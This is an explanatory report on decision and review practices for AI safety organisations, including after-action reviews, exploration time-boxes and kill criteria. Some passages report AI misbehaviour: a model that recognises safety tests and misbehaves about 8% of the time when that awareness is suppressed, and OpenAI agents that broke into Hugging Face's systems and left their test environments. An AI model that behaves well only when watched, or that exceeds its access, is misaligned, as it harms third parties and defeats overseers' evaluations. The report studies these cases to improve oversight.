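Google DeepMind also suggests a compromise for less experienced researchers, who can start with a provisional test, work towards it for a few days and then replace it if they find a better one. Anyone who goes through several rounds of exploration without confirming anything interesting should consider a project with a clear goal.

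### Exploring for longer

The same essay describes a team that succeeded with looser limits. Jack Lindsey's group of five at Anthropic prefers to start with an interesting question and try things until it understands the answer. It uses objective tests mainly to confirm a finding at the end. One project Lindsey supervised began with the vague question of what a chatbot's "assistant" character is. The researchers spent a month or two without a clear goal before finding a pattern in the model's internal activity that seemed to represent the character. This finding let them ask testable questions, such as whether strengthening the pattern made the model harder to manipulate.

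Another of the group's explorations helped to improve a safety evaluation. Anthropic's tests had found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model often recognized the tests and behaved well to pass them. Lindsey's group had been curious what would happen if it altered the model's internal activity to make it act as though it were in real use. When the group suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time.

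Google DeepMind accepts that Lindsey's group has good reasons to relax the rule. The group's members are often the first to look inside a new model, so they are likely to find something, and they are unusually good at judging which leads to pursue. Google DeepMind doubts that many other researchers have these advantages.

Whether a short limit helps depends largely on how early a good idea shows signs of working. Suppose one direction in ten is good, and a good one has a 20% chance of showing a first sign of success in any week. In eight weeks, a researcher can try four directions for two weeks each or one direction for all eight.

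| When a good direction can first show success | Chance of finding one with four short tries | Chance with one long try |
|---|---|---|
| From the first week | 14% | 8% |
| Only from the fifth week | 0% | 6% |

Short tries do better in the first row, even though they would abandon 64% of good directions. In the second row, they can never work. A researcher choosing a time-box should therefore ask how long similar discoveries took to show anything. Judging by the assistant project, this sometimes takes more than two weeks.

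Critics think the deepest work belongs in the second row. One commenter under the essay argued that nobody can explain in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and might never have developed them if they had considered only plans likely to pay off within ten years. Another reader answered that the great majority of progress comes from modest steps. Both may be right, since a few discoveries can be worth more than many modest steps.

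Google DeepMind concedes that its limits may mean missing some breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much that matters. They agree that part of the field should do open-ended basic science, but they think too many researchers already prefer it, and that people more often persist too long with a bad idea than give up too soon on a good one. They describe the two weeks as a check-in. A researcher who is making progress or still has ideas can continue, and one whose approach has failed can try another on the same problem.

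That is milder than the rule's limit of one extension, and the difference matters for slow ideas. The Hughes results partly support the critics, because the gains took years to appear. But even the Hughes scientists faced reviews and regular criticism from their peers. A field can support a few people who explore for years. A group of twelve that funds one of them should make that decision openly rather than through a series of two-week extensions.

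### When timelines are short

Salamon's principle is that people who don't yet know the solution should protect their general abilities, even in a short emergency. This is the best reply to someone who expects AI to transform the world within two years and feels there is no time to explore. Nobody knows which tests will make AI safer, so a group that stops exploring relies entirely on whatever plan it had when it became frightened.

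Her principle doesn't guarantee that any particular fortnight will be well spent, and short timelines rule out some kinds of exploration. An idea that needs five years to mature is a poor choice for a group that thinks it has two. Google DeepMind's team thinks human-level AI is likely enough to arrive within two to five years that it particularly values work that would produce results in that time. The team would still want fast feedback if human-level AI were twenty years away, because it thinks fast feedback speeds up research.

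A two-week exploration takes less than 2% of two years. A group can reasonably postpone the exploration during the last two weeks before a deadline, when everyone knows what they have to do, as long as the group immediately sets a new date.

### One day a week or two weeks a quarter

The research group compares two schedules for the four builders, one day a week and one two-week block a quarter. Over a 13-week quarter, the weekly schedule gives each builder 13 days and the block gives 10. Over six months, the weekly days would take 4.8 of the project's 24 person-months and the blocks would take 3.7.

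Every return to a difficult question takes time, so the weekly days are less generous than they look. If a builder needs half a day to remember where she was and set up her experiment again, she loses 13 half-days a quarter with the weekly schedule and one with the block.

| Time lost at each start | Useful days, one day a week | Useful days, one two-week block |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 11.4 | 9.9 |
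| Two hours | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| Half a day | 6.5 | 9.5 |

With an eight-hour day, the two schedules break even at two hours. The table's figures also depend on the builders taking every day the group gives them. If they took only half, as Google's staff apparently did, they would have six or seven days a quarter before subtracting the time lost to restarts. With the block, one emergency can cancel the whole quarter's exploration.

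The builders want to study how models behave when they recognize a test. This work takes a long time to set up, so the group chooses the block. It schedules the first one for 3–14 May 2027, just after the April deadline for the kill criterion. If the suite had missed the criterion, the builders could still have used those two weeks before starting their next project. The other eight researchers mostly want to read and try small things, so they take half a day each week.

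One builder suspects that models pass some of the suite's tests because they recognize them as tests. She spends four days reading transcripts, then tells a colleague outside the project what she has noticed. By the second week she predicts that the models will break the rules more often if she rewrites three tests to look like ordinary office work. They do so on two of the three. She brings this result to the June review, where the group must decide whether to rewrite the other twelve tests. Another builder finds nothing, writes half a page about what he tried and goes back to work on the suite. The director thanks both of them, because a builder who expects to be penalized for finding nothing in two weeks will choose a safer question in August.

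## After-action reviews

In an after-action review, or debrief, a team meets soon after an event to compare what it intended with what happened, work out why, and agree on what to change. The builder whose exploration failed could describe it in half a page because he had worked alone, but when several people work on something for weeks, each sees a different part of it, and they often disagree about what happened before they even discuss why.

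### How the US Army developed the review

Before the 1970s, the senior umpire of a US Army exercise usually lectured the soldiers afterward on what they had done wrong. Umpires decided who had won a mock battle from impressions such as the size, speed and noise of the attacking force. According to Morrison and Meliza's *Foundations of the After Action Review Process* (1999), soldiers resented these critiques and often didn't believe them, because they rested mostly on opinion.

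A better model came from the historian S. L. A. Marshall, who found during the Second World War that he couldn't reconstruct battles from official records. He gathered the soldiers immediately after the fighting and used questions to lead the group through what had happened. Army historians held more than 2,000 of these interviews in Europe alone.

In the 1970s Army researchers combined this kind of group discussion with better records of who had hit whom. In a 1973 exercise system, every soldier had a number on his helmet and a telescope on his rifle. To "shoot" an opponent, he read the opponent's number through the telescope, fired a blank and reported the number to a controller. During early trials of such systems, soldiers began meeting on their own afterwards to work out what had happened. Laser equipment later recorded hits more accurately, and the National Training Center in California,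 which held its first mock battles in 1982, made the review its main way of giving feedback.

Officers were slow to accept the after-action review. According to *The U.S. Army's After Action Reviews* (2023), the Army's chief of staff thought acceptance took a decade. The turning point was the Gulf War, when small groups of soldiers started to review their missions in foxholes and around vehicles. The Army's early studies had shown that the new exercises taught tactics well, but did not test the review separately.

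The U.S. Army's *Leader's Guide to After-Action Reviews (AAR)* (2013) divides the discussion into four parts, which amount to these questions:

- What did we intend to happen?
- What happened?
- What went right or wrong?
- What should we do differently next time, and who will make the change?

A facilitator asks open questions and leaves the answers to the people who did the work. At the training centres, the facilitator is usually an outside trainer who watched the exercise and took notes. The U.S. Army prefers outside trainers who rank at least as high as the unit's leader, but it values experience over rank when it can't have both. A platoon's review includes everyone in the platoon and takes 30 to 45 minutes. A squad that has just fought a skirmish can hold a review on the spot, using pinecones to show where each person was.

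Good records save time and prevent arguments. Morrison and Meliza point out that people could watch a replay of a 15-minute engagement to learn that only two of four tanks had fired, or see this immediately in a table of rounds fired. Soldiers who played the enemy can also join the review, because they saw things the unit could not.

The discussion of causes needs the most persistence. Salter and Klein (2007), in *After Action Reviews*, give an example of a facilitator getting more from an incident than the obvious lesson. A soldier had fired his weapon by accident. The easy answer was that he had left the safety catch off, but the facilitator asked what the unit had learned, which brought out that the soldier had received very little training on that weapon. His platoon leader decided to train everyone on every weapon the platoon used.

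### A 45-minute format

The times below roughly follow a handbook from another Army training centre, which recommends spending a quarter of the meeting on what happened, a quarter on why, and half on how to fix it.

| Minutes | Question | What the group does |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | What did we intend? | Reads out the decision journal entry, including the forecasts |
| 8 | What happened? | Builds a timeline from messages, logs and dates, and hears from the most junior member first |
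| 11 | Why? | Takes at least one success and one failure, and looks for the causes of each |
| 20 | What will we do next time? | Compares possible changes and chooses one or two |
| 2 | Who will do it, and by when? | Reads back each change with its owner and date |

With all twelve researchers, this takes nine hours of the group's time.

After-action reviews should cover successes as well as failures. Most people ask why only when something has gone wrong. *After-Event Reviews* (Ellis and Davidi, 2005) compared two companies of Israeli soldiers on a navigation course. After each day's exercise, one company reviewed only its failures, and the other reviewed both its failures and its successes. The soldiers who reviewed both improved significantly more. At the start, soldiers in both companies gave richer explanations of their failures than of their successes, but this gap gradually closed.

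The experiment compared only two companies, so a better instructor or keener soldiers could account for some of the difference. The army also refused to let any company go without reviews or review only successes, so the experiment can't show how well either would have worked. The reasoning for reviewing successes as well as failures is still convincing. A team that succeeded by luck will repeat its mistakes with more confidence, and a routine that worked last year may fail when conditions change.

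**Reviews should be separate from performance appraisals.** People won't describe their mistakes honestly if doing so may lose them a promotion. *After Action Review*, a template from the International Association of Chiefs of Police, prohibits looking for someone to blame and keeps anything said in the meeting out of personnel evaluations. It also forbids passing information to bosses, but a group of twelve can't follow that rule when its director is in the room. The director can instead promise that no mistake admitted in a review will count against anyone. The promise should exclude deliberate misconduct, and the director should say so before the meeting starts.

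**A review should end with one or two changes.** A group that writes down fifteen lessons has usually avoided deciding which ones matter. In the U.S. Army's procedure, the unit also names the person responsible for each change. A research group should also set a date for each change, since it may not repeat the task for months.

### What the meta-analyses found

After-action reviews have more experimental support than most of the nine practices in the table. In 2013 Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli pooled 46 samples of people or teams and found that those who held debriefs performed better, with an average effect of d = 0.67. Keiser and Arthur pooled 61 studies of 915 teams and 3,499 individuals and found an average effect of d = 0.79 (*A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)*, 2021).

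The statistic d is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread. Suppose teams that hold no reviews average 60 points in an exercise, with a standard deviation of 15. A d of 0.67 means teams with reviews average about 70. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average team with reviews would score higher than about 75% of teams without them.

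People often describe the 2013 result as a 20% to 25% improvement, which is easy to misread. Allen, Reiter-Palmon and colleagues (2018) write in *Debriefs* that well-run debriefs can improve team effectiveness by 25%. But Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's percentages match the rise in percentile for each effect, so 25% means moving from the 50th percentile to the 75th. In the example above, the score itself rose by only 17%. The 25% figure does not mean that reviews will give a group a quarter more output or a quarter fewer mistakes.

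| | Tannenbaum and Cerasoli | Keiser and Arthur |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect (d) | 0.67, or 0.54 without three unusually large results | 0.79 |
| What they measured | Performance | Performance, but also knowledge, teamwork and attitudes |
| Matching the review to the team or the individual | Helps | Helps |
| Video or other records | Little difference | Help |
| Who should lead | A facilitator (0.75, against 0.25 without one) | For teams, the members themselves |

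The two analyses measured different things, so the larger figure in 2021 does not show that reviews have become more effective. Matching means, for example, that a team discusses how the team could improve rather than how one member could.

The disagreement about facilitators matters most to a small group, because hiring one costs money. The 2013 figure for reviews without a facilitator comes from only two samples, so the later analysis is probably a better guide. One of the twelve researchers can therefore lead the review, preferably someone who didn't run the work. Keiser and Arthur found that highly structured reviews worked better in the military but made little difference in healthcare. QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews*, a summary for American child welfare agencies, simplifies this to say that structure doesn't matter.

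Many studies in the 2013 analysis did not assign people to reviews at random. Twenty-nine of the 46 samples only compared people with their own earlier performance, so practice alone could have improved their scores. But the 17 samples with a separate control group showed an effect at least as large, so practice is unlikely to explain the whole result. Effects were nearly twice as large when somebody rated the performance (1.07) as when researchers measured it objectively (0.58), which is a reason to trust the lower figures more.

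### Why strategy is harder to review

Forty of the 46 samples in the 2013 analysis came from simulations, and QIC-WD also notes that most of the rigorous research took place in training. The six samples from real work showed a similar benefit, but that is a small number. None of this research tested whether reviews help people choose a strategy.

A soldier on the navigation course who missed a checkpoint knew it the same day, could compare his route with a map, and tried again in the next exercise. A research group, however, may wait a year to learn whether it chose the right project. By then the people and the AI models have changed, and the next choice is about something else. The group also never learns how the second-best project would have gone.

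The Army unit that plays the enemy at the National Training Center almost always beats visiting brigades with more soldiers and better equipment. Its admirers credit its rigorous reviews, but it also fights similar battles again and again, so it can test each lesson soon after learning it.

Reviews are likely to help a research group most with work it repeats, such as estimating schedules, running tests and dealing with developers. Soon after a strategic decision, the group can review how it made the decision, and it can review the result when there is one. The scored forecasts in the decision journal give it some facts to work with before then.

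### How reviews turn into lectures and rituals

Facilitators often slip back into the lecture that the review replaced. Salter and Klein examined forty platoon and company reviews at an Army training centre. Some were excellent, but many well-trained facilitators talked too much, often because they had prepared slides and wanted to use them all. One asked whether the unit had taken any detainees and discussed the topic even after hearing that it had not. In an older study of six recorded reviews, the leaders made 5.5 comments for every question they asked. The leader who asked the most questions also got the most participation.

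A facilitator who asks a question and gets no answer should wait rather than answer it for the group. It helps to let the most junior people speak first, because they find it hard to add anything after a senior colleague has spoken.

A review can also turn to blame without anyone raising their voice. If the first explanation names a person, others may accept it with relief and stop looking for causes. Allen and colleagues warn that a poor debrief can also do the opposite, spreading responsibility so widely that nobody has to change anything, and that it can reinforce a false account of what happened. The team may then be worse off than if it had not met, because its members now agree on that false account.

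The most common failure is probably that nobody applies the lessons. Neither meta-analysis counted how many of the agreed changes were made, but accounts from practice are discouraging. *Experiential Learning as a Solution to a Familiar Army Problem*, an article on The Cove, a professional development site for the Australian Army, describes a cycle in which a review finds familiar problems, the unit proposes new procedures, nobody reads the report, and new people have the same problems in the next exercise. CBS News' *Learning in the Thick of It* describes a similar case in business, in which a manufacturing executive read the review of a failed project and realized with horror that the team was discovering mistakes it had already made twice.

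These are anecdotes, so they can't show how often lessons disappear. A group can easily measure how often its own do by starting each review with the changes it agreed to last time and counting how many it made. If it made fewer than half, it should agree to fewer changes or find out what prevented the rest before adding more.

### Reviewing the evaluation suite

The twelve researchers hold a review on the afternoon of Friday 30 April 2027, after both developers have confirmed that the suite met its kill criterion. Everyone is pleased, which makes it a bad time to judge how well they decided. Ellis and Davidi cite research in which managers were more likely to call a past decision good if it had turned out well.

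To separate decisions from luck, the group asks three questions about each event:

1. What did we know at the time, or could have found out cheaply?
2. Knowing only that, would we make the same decision again?
3. How likely did we think this result was?

The members answer from the journal and their messages, without relying on memory.

| What happened | What the records show | What the group concludes |
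|---|---|---|
| The first developer got the suite running on 19 March, after three hours of help by video call. | The director knew that installation was slow, but the developer was about to fix its testing schedule. | A sound decision with some good luck. The developer's engineer happened to have a free afternoon. |
| The outside engineer failed to install the suite within an hour on 26 March. | The group gave this an 80% chance of success on 1 March. Two weeks later, its most junior member needed five hours. | A mistake. The forecast was reasonable when the group made it, but nobody revised it or started on the installation problem. |
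| The second developer finished only a day before the deadline. | The group sent a repaired version with 18 days to spare. The developer's engineer then fell ill for a week. | Bad luck. The group had left a sensible margin, so it changes nothing. |

The failed installation test would be weak evidence by itself. Suppose one in five of the members' 80% forecasts would fail if their forecasting was sound, and half would fail if it was sloppy. If they had been 80% sure it was sound, one failure would lower that to about 62%. The five-hour installation is much stronger evidence because it shows exactly what they overlooked and when.

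One member suggests banning early deliveries to developers, since the first one could easily have gone wrong. The group rejects the ban because the director had a good reason to hurry, and because the group would lose the next developer with a fixed schedule. It agrees instead that, from 21 May, the test designer will install the suite on a clean computer every Friday. It also agrees that the project lead will ask at each Monday meeting whether anyone has learned something that should change a forecast in the journal.

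At the June review, the group finds that the test designer did the installation on both Fridays, but the project lead forgot to ask about forecasts. The group adds the question to the written Monday agenda so that he no longer has to remember it.

### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack ended on 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. A company that learns about an incident a week late has lost some of the benefit of a quick review, though agents leave a more complete record than soldiers do.

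OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, just over six weeks after the attack. METR and Redwood Research, the two safety organizations that had also reviewed OpenAI's internal systems, published reports the same day. METR called its investigation brief. The investigation covered what the agents did, how they reasoned and how they worked together, so it depended on OpenAI's internal records.

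METR's most useful finding was that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers. If METR is right, guarding the answers better would not remove the motive. Reviewers who had looked only at the damage, and not its cause, might well have recommended better guarding.

After the attack, OpenAI paused some training, tightened its security requirements and built a new monitoring system. Much of this began before the reports came out, which is sensible when the danger might return. But OpenAI restarted its largest training run two days after they were published, so the public had almost no time to compare the findings with the repairs. In September a new security problem led to another pause, so the first reviews and repairs had evidently missed some causes or left them in place.

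The outside reports made it harder for OpenAI to settle on a flattering account of what had happened. They would have been more useful alongside a public table listing each finding, the change made in response, an owner and a date. Outsiders could then have seen in September whether the new problem arose because OpenAI had missed a lesson or because it had not yet applied one.

### Coordinal Research's post-mortem

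Small organizations can publish reviews too, and they can be more candid about individual decisions. Coordinal Research, a start-up, tried to build a platform where AI would run safety experiments for researchers. Its founder closed it in 2026, after about a year and a half, $125,000 of investment and two splits with co-founders, and published an account of what went wrong.

The founder sums up the failure as trying to do too much with too little, and lists late feedback as one of several causes. The founder's standards were so high that hardly anything seemed ready to show, and the list of urgent tasks kept growing. In early 2025 a potential funder saw a demonstration and advised making the interface much better. The founder worked on it, but when a friend tried the platform in February 2026, the friend couldn't figure out how to use it. The founder then realized the product was much less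 ready than it had seemed. A friend could have tried a crude version many months earlier, as the developers did with the evaluation suite.

The company also had too many side projects, including workshops and tools for overseeing AI agents. The founder wishes it had set sharper milestones and ignored more of them. In a late effort toward one such milestone, the founder raised the system's average score on a set of AI research tasks from 0.547 to 1.624 in about a month, with roughly $30,000 of computing. Outsiders could understand that number, and the founder thinks the work should have started six to ten months sooner.

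This is one person's account, written after the outcome, so hindsight may make some choices look worse than they were. Some causes were outside the founder's control. Large AI companies released tools that did much of what Coordinal was building, and a major funder declined a $1 million budget, citing too little research experience. Earlier feedback might only have shown sooner that the company should close, but that would still have saved the founder months of unpaid work.

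The Coordinal post-mortem assigns no changes, because no organization was left to make them. A founder who recognizes the same habits could still use it, for example by choosing one person outside the company to try the product this month and writing down beforehand what that person should be able to do without help.

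## Putting the practices to work in an AI safety organization

Most of these practices developed in settings where people repeat the same task and soon learn how it went. An AI safety organization gets much less feedback than an aircraft carrier's crew, and this and other differences affect which practices it can copy unchanged.

### What is different about AI safety work

Results arrive late, and people can interpret them in more than one way. Redwood Research stopped one of its projects after several months, and an adviser on the project thought stopping after one or two would have been better. But NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted the project's paper, so by academic standards the project had succeeded. A funder that judged projects by their publications might have paid for a similar one.

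Small staffs and few funders make candour harder. Assigning two people to red teaming takes up a sixth of a twelve-person group. One outside overview of Redwood's funding listed just over $21 million, of which $20 million came from Open Philanthropy. A director who depends that heavily on one funder has a reason not to mention in the third month that a project is failing.

People in the field also disagree about what success would be. The mistakes that interviewees listed in *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) included both supporting the leading AI companies, which fed a race, and campaigning for an unhelpful pause. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was available for an interview, so the real range of opinion is probably wider. An after-action review can show a group that it missed its goal, but not whether the goal was worth pursuing.

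AI companies get faster feedback because their models leave detailed records, but someone still has to act on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

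Worrying about AI risk doesn't make an organization reliable. In *Carefully bootstrapped alignment is organizationally hard*, a member of Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, recalls the team's embarrassment at temporarily breaking the site on Petrov Day, which honours a Soviet officer who correctly judged that a missile warning was false. The writer was optimistic that Lightcone could become trustworthy enough to build powerful AI, but only if it changed its culture significantly.

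### Which organizations meet the conditions

The table gives a rough judgment for three kinds of organization: a research nonprofit like the group of twelve, a funder that makes many grants, and a safety team inside an AI company.

| Practice | What it needs | Research nonprofit | Funder | Company safety team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediating assessments | Choices that people can rate on the same attributes | Once or twice a year | Yes, for every grant | Yes, for each model |
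| Premortem | A written plan that people can still change | Yes | Yes, before it approves a grant | Only if the release date can move |
| Strategy red team | People who didn't write the plan, and a sponsor who must answer them | Needs outsiders | Yes, from its other programmes | Has the people, but executives set the strategy |
| Kill criteria | An early result that separates good projects from bad, and someone who can enforce the rule | Has to look hard for the result | Yes, if it pays in stages | Has the results, but often lacks the authority |
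| Decision journal | Dozens of forecasts that resolve within months | Slowly | Yes | Yes |
| Speaking-up norms | A leader who answers, and someone to turn to if not | Needs a board member | Yes for staff, but grantees fear for their money | Has formal channels, with patchy protection |
| Scheduled reviews | Freedom to change the plan | Only if its grants allow it | Yes | For its own research |
| Protected exploration | Hours that a deadline can't take | Only if its grants allow it | Can pay others to explore | Yes, if managers defend the hours |
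| After-action review | A clear event, good records and another attempt at the task | For tests and deadlines | For grant rounds | Yes |

A nonprofit usually has authority over its own plan but lacks outsiders to challenge it. Two twelve-person nonprofits could solve this without spending money by lending each other a red teamer for a week each year. A company's safety team has the opposite problem. It can hold an excellent premortem on a release without anyone present who has the authority to delay that release, so it should invite the executive who does.

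Funders could do the most to improve conditions for everyone else. A funder might promise in the grant agreement that a group which stops at its own kill criterion can keep the remaining money for its second-best project. With this clause, if the suite had missed its milestone in April, the group could have told its funder immediately without putting four salaries at risk. Some groups might use the clause to drop dull projects, which is another reason to have an outsider check the result.

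### How organizations set their strategy

BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, published an account of 11 strategy methods by a staff member who spent more than 100 hours on strategy in one January. The obvious method, listing every risk and looking for ways to block it, worked badly. About five major risks led to some 25 scenarios, 125 steps and potentially thousands of interventions. Most were small fixes, and there was no clear way to rank them or combine them into a plan.

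BlueDot got clearer direction by working backwards from success. It divided the path to a good outcome into milestones, such as learning to control powerful AI and then ensuring that developers deploy only AI they can control. It looked for actions that would help with several milestones at once, such as buying time or making it easier to learn from small mistakes. The milestones were less neatly ordered than they first seemed. This is one writer's experience, but it suggests a good exercise for a strategy review.

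The evaluation suite will make a model safer only if a developer runs it, it reveals a real problem, the developer believes the result, and someone then fixes the model or delays it. Suppose the twelve researchers estimate the chances of these steps at 60%, 50%, 70% and 40%, each assuming the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all four is about 8%. Raising the last figure to 60% would help as much as raising the first to 90%, so the group might do better to spend a month learning what makes developers act on a bad result than recruiting more developers.

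Other accounts describe different methods. Convergence Analysis' *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* describes scenario planning as a core part of one of the group's programmes, on the grounds that neither experts nor forecasters predict AI reliably. *The Checklist* (2024), by the leader of a safety research group at Anthropic, mentions "countless leadership discussions" of medium- and long-term safety strategy. Frequent discussion is a good sign, but it doesn't force leaders to decide which work to stop.

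Some researchers have found their own ways to question their work. For many months, one set aside a day a week, usually Friday, to ask how his detailed work served its purpose, because he had noticed that he otherwise spent too long on details. Another had argued that tests of AI models might do more harm than good, since no company was ever required to change anything in response. The EU's AI Act then gave such tests legal force, and two years after making the argument, this researcher works at an organization that runs them. The researcher has changed strategy about a dozen times and wishes more people would schedule regular attempts to refute their own arguments.

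### What organizations have adopted

Anthropic has the best-documented system of internal challenge. Hubinger (2024) explains in *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic* that company policy required internal feedback on every report about a model's capabilities or safeguards, to inform the final decision by the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy. His team acts as a "second line of defense" by looking for flaws in the work of the people who ran the tests and built the safeguards.

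In 2025 Anthropic published two reviews of a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, one by that team and one by METR. The report's writers largely agreed with the reviewers, disputed some of their concerns and listed possible improvements in an appendix. They published without waiting for everyone to agree, which was sensible because readers could judge the disagreements for themselves and seeking consensus might have taken months.

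Anthropic has also set conditions for ending emergency work. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that each team reassigned to security in the spring had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old job, and that most had met them by early summer. Anthropic did not publish the criteria. In April it also froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after fixing them.

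After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour and reported three incidents. In a follow-up, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a faulty hacking exercise that a model can't solve without breaking the rules.

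Companies are less open about when they would stop. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, METR's policy director, Painter (2025), describes companies' safety policies as conditional red lines. But *Have we already lost?* (2026) points out that many of these policies don't mention ending a deployment.

The table lists the clearest public cases, including some from neighbouring organizations.

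| Practice | Case | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Mediating assessments | An AI safety organization uses the protocol | No public evidence found |
| Premortem | CFAR teaches Murphyjitsu at its workshops | Routine |
| Premortem | Manifund asks applicants how their projects might fail | Routine |
| Premortem | An AI safety team holds one on its own plan | No public evidence found |
| Red team | Anthropic's stress-testing team reviews safety reports | Routine |
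| Red team | METR staff work inside Anthropic | Routine since October 2026 |
| Red team | The effective altruism movement held a criticism contest in 2022 | One-off |
| Kill criteria | OpenAI expects teams to pause an activity if they can't clear a top-priority alert in 30 minutes | Routine |
| Kill criteria | Anthropic set exit criteria for reassigned teams | One-off |
| Kill criteria | A research nonprofit publishes a result and a date that would end a project | No public evidence found |
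| Forecasts | Open Philanthropy's staff attached forecasts to grants | Routine |
| Forecasts | The AI Futures Project grades and updates its forecasts | Routine |
| Decision journal | An AI safety organization records its reasons and alternatives on the day it decides | No public evidence found |
| Speaking up | OpenAI and Anthropic accept anonymous reports from staff | Routine |
| Speaking up | An AI safety organization trains its staff as airlines do | No public evidence found |
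| Strategy review | OpenAI assesses its safety framework at least once a year | Routine |
| Strategy review | BlueDot spent 100 hours on strategy | One-off |
| Pause | Anthropic froze its training environments for a month | One-off |
| Pause | Developers must produce safety documentation before continuing a large training run | Proposed by OpenAI |
| Exploration | Google DeepMind's interpretability team limits open-ended work to about two weeks | Routine |
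| After-action review | Anthropic searched its past test runs | One-off |
| After-action review | Coordinal's founder published a post-mortem | One-off |
| After-action review | An AI safety organization holds them after ordinary projects | No public evidence found |

Organizations may well follow some of the practices that lack public examples, since they have little reason to publish a decision journal. But a founder looking for a working example to copy will find far more about how large companies handle dangerous models than about how a small group decides what to work on.

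### What a year of the practices costs

At 1,800 working hours per person, the twelve researchers have 21,600 hours a year. A fairly full programme would take 3% of them.

| Practice | Calculation | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Two 90-minute premortems | 2 × 1.5 × 12 people | 36 |
| Monthly 45-minute after-action reviews | 12 × 0.75 × 12 people | 108 |
| Four one-day strategy reviews | 4 × 8 × 12 people | 384 |
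| Decision journals, 15 minutes a week | 52 × 0.25 × 3 project leads | 39 |
| One red team for a week | 40 × 2 people | 80 |
| **Total** | **3.0% of 21,600** | **647** |
| Exploration | 10% of 21,600 | 2,160 |
| **Total with exploration** | **13.0% of 21,600** | **2,807** |

Kill criteria and speaking-up norms are not listed separately because people apply them in other meetings. Strategy reviews account for well over half of the 647 hours. The group's June review took 43 hours, including preparation, and four reviews of that length would lower the total to 435 hours, or 2%. A full-day review is worthwhile when the group has several new projects to compare. The allowance for exploration is a little below the group's chosen level of about 12% of its time.

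For comparison, OpenAI estimates that its new system for monitoring AI agents uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Staff time and computing power aren't interchangeable, but an organization that uses that much computing power to check its models can probably spare 3% of its staff time to check its own decisions.

The practices may also save more time than they take. By the group's estimates, the kill criterion raised the expected gain from the suite by 3.4 person-months, or about 510 hours. That figure rests on guesses about one project, so the group would be unwise to present it to a funder as a measured saving.

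### Which practices to adopt first

A group that introduces everything in the same month will probably end up filling in forms. It should begin with one large project that it hasn't yet promised to anyone:

1. Hold a premortem, then turn the most likely failure into a kill criterion and record both in a journal entry. This takes an afternoon and produces the records that the later practices need.
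2. From the same week, have the director ask for objections before giving an opinion. This takes no extra time.
3. Hold an after-action review at the first milestone. Reviews have the strongest experimental support of all these practices, but without the journal entry people would argue about what they had expected.
4. Start quarterly strategy reviews once the journal has a few entries to reread.
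5. Commission a red team before the next decision that would be costly to reverse.
6. Schedule a block of exploration just after a deadline, when it is easiest to defend.

If the group can spare only 1% of its time, it has 216 hours. It can keep both premortems (36 hours), the journals (39), one after-action review a quarter (36) and two of the shorter strategy reviews (86). These take 197 hours, which leaves 19 for setting kill criteria.

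The group should cut the red team first, because it would take more than a third of the budget. Inviting one sceptical outsider to each premortem would replace a small part of the red team's work. The group also has to cut exploration, which would take ten times the whole budget. Over several years this cut does the most damage, so the group should set a date for restoring exploration.

A founder working alone needs less than this but still needs outsiders. One guide for people starting AI safety projects describes a tool with twelve users after six months, whose makers keep adding features in the hope that something will change. The guide treats impact as adoption multiplied by effectiveness, so a founder should have one kill criterion for whether people use the product and another for whether it changes what they do.

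A third criterion should concern money. Coordinal's founder came to think small grants can do harm, because they keep a project going without paying for the work it needs. The founder also thought such work required six to twelve months uninterrupted by fundraising. A founder in that position could decide to stop on 1 September unless the project has enough money by then for six months of full-time work.

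### The minimum for an acute crisis

Sometimes the group really does have to act within days. Suppose a developer calls on a Thursday morning because it has seen signs of a dangerous ability in a model that it plans to release on Tuesday. It wants the suite's results by Sunday night. The group has no time for a red team or a day of strategy, but it can still do four things:

- **A ten-minute premortem.** At noon on Thursday, the members decide that the likeliest failure is an exhausted person misreading a result at three in the morning. Two people will therefore read every result.
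- **One named challenger.** A researcher who isn't running the tests keeps normal hours and reads the conclusions on Sunday afternoon. The project lead must answer her objections before sending anything.
- **One stop condition.** If fewer than ten of the 15 tests have run properly by noon on Sunday, the group will tell the developer that it has no conclusion. Otherwise, a developer in a hurry might take a partial result to mean that the model is safe.
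- **A dated review.** The group meets at ten on Wednesday for 45 minutes to discuss what happened and to decide whether the crisis is over.

The premortem and the review take 11 hours of the group's time. The review date keeps people from treating an emergency as permanent. If the group falls back on this minimum three times in a quarter, it is under sustained urgency and should return to the full programme.

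### Telling a working practice from a ritual

People can follow every step of a procedure without letting it change anything. When Anthropic's automated monitors flagged training environments as faulty, staff reviewed each flag and sometimes dismissed correct ones as false alarms. This left flawed environments in training longer than they should have been. Counting completed reviews would have missed the problem. Anthropic found it by checking what had happened to the flags, and it is now tightening the rules for dismissing them.

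A board or funder should likewise ask what happened because of a practice, and not how often people held the meeting.

| What to inspect | Sign of a working practice | Sign of a ritual |
|---|---|---|
| The plan before and after a premortem | Somebody cut, delayed or redesigned part of the work | The only addition is a list of risks |
| Red-team findings and the replies | Each reply names a change or gives a reason for refusing one | Most replies are "noted" |
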